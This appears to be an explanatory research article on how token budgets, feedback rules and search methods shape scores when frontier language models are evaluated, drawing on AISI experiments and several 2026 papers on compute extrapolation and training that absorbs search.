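In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found support for the second hypothesis. They tested three generations of models from both Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They used the same simple agent software for all six models and allowed budgets well above those in most published evaluations.

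After submitting an answer, an agent could keep working and submit again. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half, only that the system had saved it. When the history grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part.

| Benchmark | Usual maximum budget, in tokens | New budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
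| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software gains are small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large barely helped. AISI thinks extra compute does little where an agent can't check its own work.

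Newer models solved harder tasks at large budgets, and did so more reliably. In the FrontierMath part of the experiment, which used only 12 problems, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. This fits the second hypothesis, since larger budgets helped better models more.

But McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models gained less from separate attempts on all five benchmarks. They compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Submitting again also tended to help newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, because they were right more often the first time.

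The two hypotheses describe different ways to use compute. As models improve, independent restarts seem to become less useful and longer runs more useful. This doesn't mean that evaluation matters less, because an agent in a long run can test its work and act on the results. The model now makes more of the decisions about when to evaluate.

External feedback still mattered where the agents couldn't judge their own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when agents were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they weren't. These gains overstate what a user would get, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, and an agent told its answer was wrong could keep guessing.

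### Compute beyond the range used in training

Older models may have stopped improving early because of how their developers trained them. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) distinguishes scaling up to the compute per task used in training from scaling beyond it.

Suppose a model writes at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per problem during training. Giving it 50,000 tokens instead of 10,000 will probably help, because it has learned to use that many. A million tokens may or may not help. Tillman calls continued improvement past the training range "compute extrapolation". Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 probably lacked it, and he thinks AI companies have begun to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

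One unusually long training task shouldn't change the definition, so Tillman sets the limit at a level N such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts:

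performance at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve fitted to results below N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N, and the curve predicts 60% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 54%, p is 0.4.

An outer loop can help a model that stops improving when a single call runs longer than those in training. SimpleTES, for example, can make 50,000 calls to a model while keeping each one within the training length. A model that extrapolates well to longer calls has less need of an outer loop, though its user may have more reason to pay for a long run. This could explain why better models can make elaborate search programs less useful but large budgets more worthwhile.

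Outside researchers have difficulty testing whether a model is using more compute per task than it did in training, because companies don't usually publish the training figure. McFadyen and colleagues showed that newer models continued to improve at larger budgets, but couldn't tell whether those budgets exceeded the training range.

### Fixed search programs and agents

If better models mainly improve at directing their own work, a fixed search program may prevent them from using that ability. *AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the design of heuristics, which are quick rules for finding good solutions to hard problems. One of the problems was the orienteering problem, in which a traveler must collect as many points as possible from scattered places within a limited distance.

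EoH and ReEvo follow a fixed search procedure, while in AHD Agent the model controls when to run a test, when to examine the problem data and when to stop. On the orienteering problem, the agent's heuristics fell 29.14% short of the optimal score with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14.35% short with a 397-billion-parameter one. EoH and ReEvo didn't improve consistently with larger models.

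The same paper's results with two other models show how much a weak model can depend on the fixed loop. The table averages the gaps over three problem sizes. The searches started from a heuristic with an average gap of 28.0%.

| Search method | Gap with GPT-4o | Gap with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 11.7% | 12.4% | 100 |
| EoH | 11.0% | 9.8% | 100 |
| MCTS-AHD | 10.5% | 9.2% | 100 |
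| AHD Agent | 25.8% | 12.6% | 7 with GPT-4o, 19 with DeepSeek |

GPT-4o made little progress as an agent, stopping after an average of seven tests, but did far better in the fixed programs, which made it run 100. The much newer DeepSeek model halved the agent's gap but made little difference to the fixed programs. This reduced the fixed programs' advantage on this problem, but all three still did better than the agent (ReEvo only slightly), using about five times as many tests.

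Lv and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to act as the agent. Although its training hadn't included the orienteering problem, it reached an average gap of 8.9% with about 14 tests, better than the untrained 397-billion-parameter model's 14.35%. With 100 tests, the small model's gap fell to 7.1%, so extra evaluation still helped after training.

### How training can absorb search

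Developers can train a model on the many scored candidates from a search so that it needs less search next time. Training on SimpleTES histories works this way, and TTT-Discover does it during the search. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) applied the idea to ARC-AGI with SOAR, which alternates between searching for programs and training the model on the results. Even a failed program can be useful for training, because it correctly solves a puzzle whose answers are the grids it produced.

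*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (Massoudi, Apaza et al., 2026) compares training a model to sampling more from it, on a single type of problem. The task is to choose items from a list when some pairs are worth more or less together and rules forbid certain combinations. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, had to write a program that solves such problems. The table shows how far valid solutions fell short, on average, of the best solution any method found.

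| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original model, best of 64 programs | 28.7% |
| Simple greedy rule | 22.8% |
| ShinkaEvolve, with stronger commercial models | 14.4% |
| Trained model, one program | 5.0% |
| CP-SAT, an existing solver | 1.0% |

More sampling from the original model would not have been enough. The researchers searched through 191,699 different programs from it for one that worked well on all the problems, and the best still had a gap of 24%. Many of the programs attempted simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution in order to escape a dead end. The method should compare each new solution with the current one, but 29% of these attempts compared it with the best solution so far, which makes the search get stuck, and training corrected errors like this.

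The training also relied heavily on evaluation. The model wrote 23,040 programs, and an evaluator scored each one. The other search used far more programs, 191,699, but here the scores changed the model, so later programs could be better than anything it wrote at the start. The evaluation took place in a single training run of about four hours on 12 chips, instead of separately for each new problem.

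After training, the resulting programs can take very little computation to use. Massoudi and colleagues took one program from each of three training runs and ran it unchanged on 1,000 test problems, with an average gap of 4.3%. Running a program from the trained model took about a ninetieth of the processor time needed to run and compare 64 programs from the original model, not counting training or the language model's own computation. Search can also produce reusable results, such as the LASSO solver that SimpleTES found.

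The method may be hard to transfer to other problems. Massoudi and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves and penalized programs that relied on simple sorting rules. Changing how they scaled the reward lowered the share of valid solutions from 98% to 70%. They also got good results on job scheduling, but had to adapt the evaluator and parts of the reward. For solving these problems in practice, the existing solver is better than all of the language models' programs.

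Once a model has learned from the results of a search, the same search becomes less useful on the same kind of problem. Search may still be necessary on new problems, but it can start from the trained model's better proposals. A developer would then have reason to move the evaluation budget to harder problems, as in the table at the start of this section.

### A capability score needs a budget

If newer models gain more from large token budgets, a test with a small budget can hide much of the difference between generations. AISI measures this difference using a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if a model has an 80% chance of completing it. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14.

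For models released over the past year, the estimated time horizon also grew about 60% faster at the larger budget, so it doubled in a little over 60% of the time it took at the smaller one. Someone who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how quickly they were improving.

Token limits affect long tasks most, because an agent usually needs more tokens for work that takes a person longer. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million tokens is very weak evidence that the model can't do it.

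Knowing the budget isn't enough to interpret a score, either. Astra's higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than its lower ones, and the runs differed in how much of its own reasoning it could keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluation can also make a model look too capable, for instance if it tells the model when an answer is wrong and lets it try again, but users won't have that feedback.

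McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, describing the rules for feedback and repeated attempts, and comparing models under the same conditions. ARC Prize already plots scores against cost per task, but shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. It therefore includes the o3 preview's 75.7% score but omits the run that reached 87.5%, which cost $456,000.

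The right range of budgets to test depends on who will use the result. A company choosing a model needs scores at prices it would pay. A government assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve, which is harder to establish when models keep improving far beyond their training range. AISI is therefore trying to predict performance at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets. It is also developing a minimum informative budget for each test by checking whether a larger budget would still let the model solve harder tasks.
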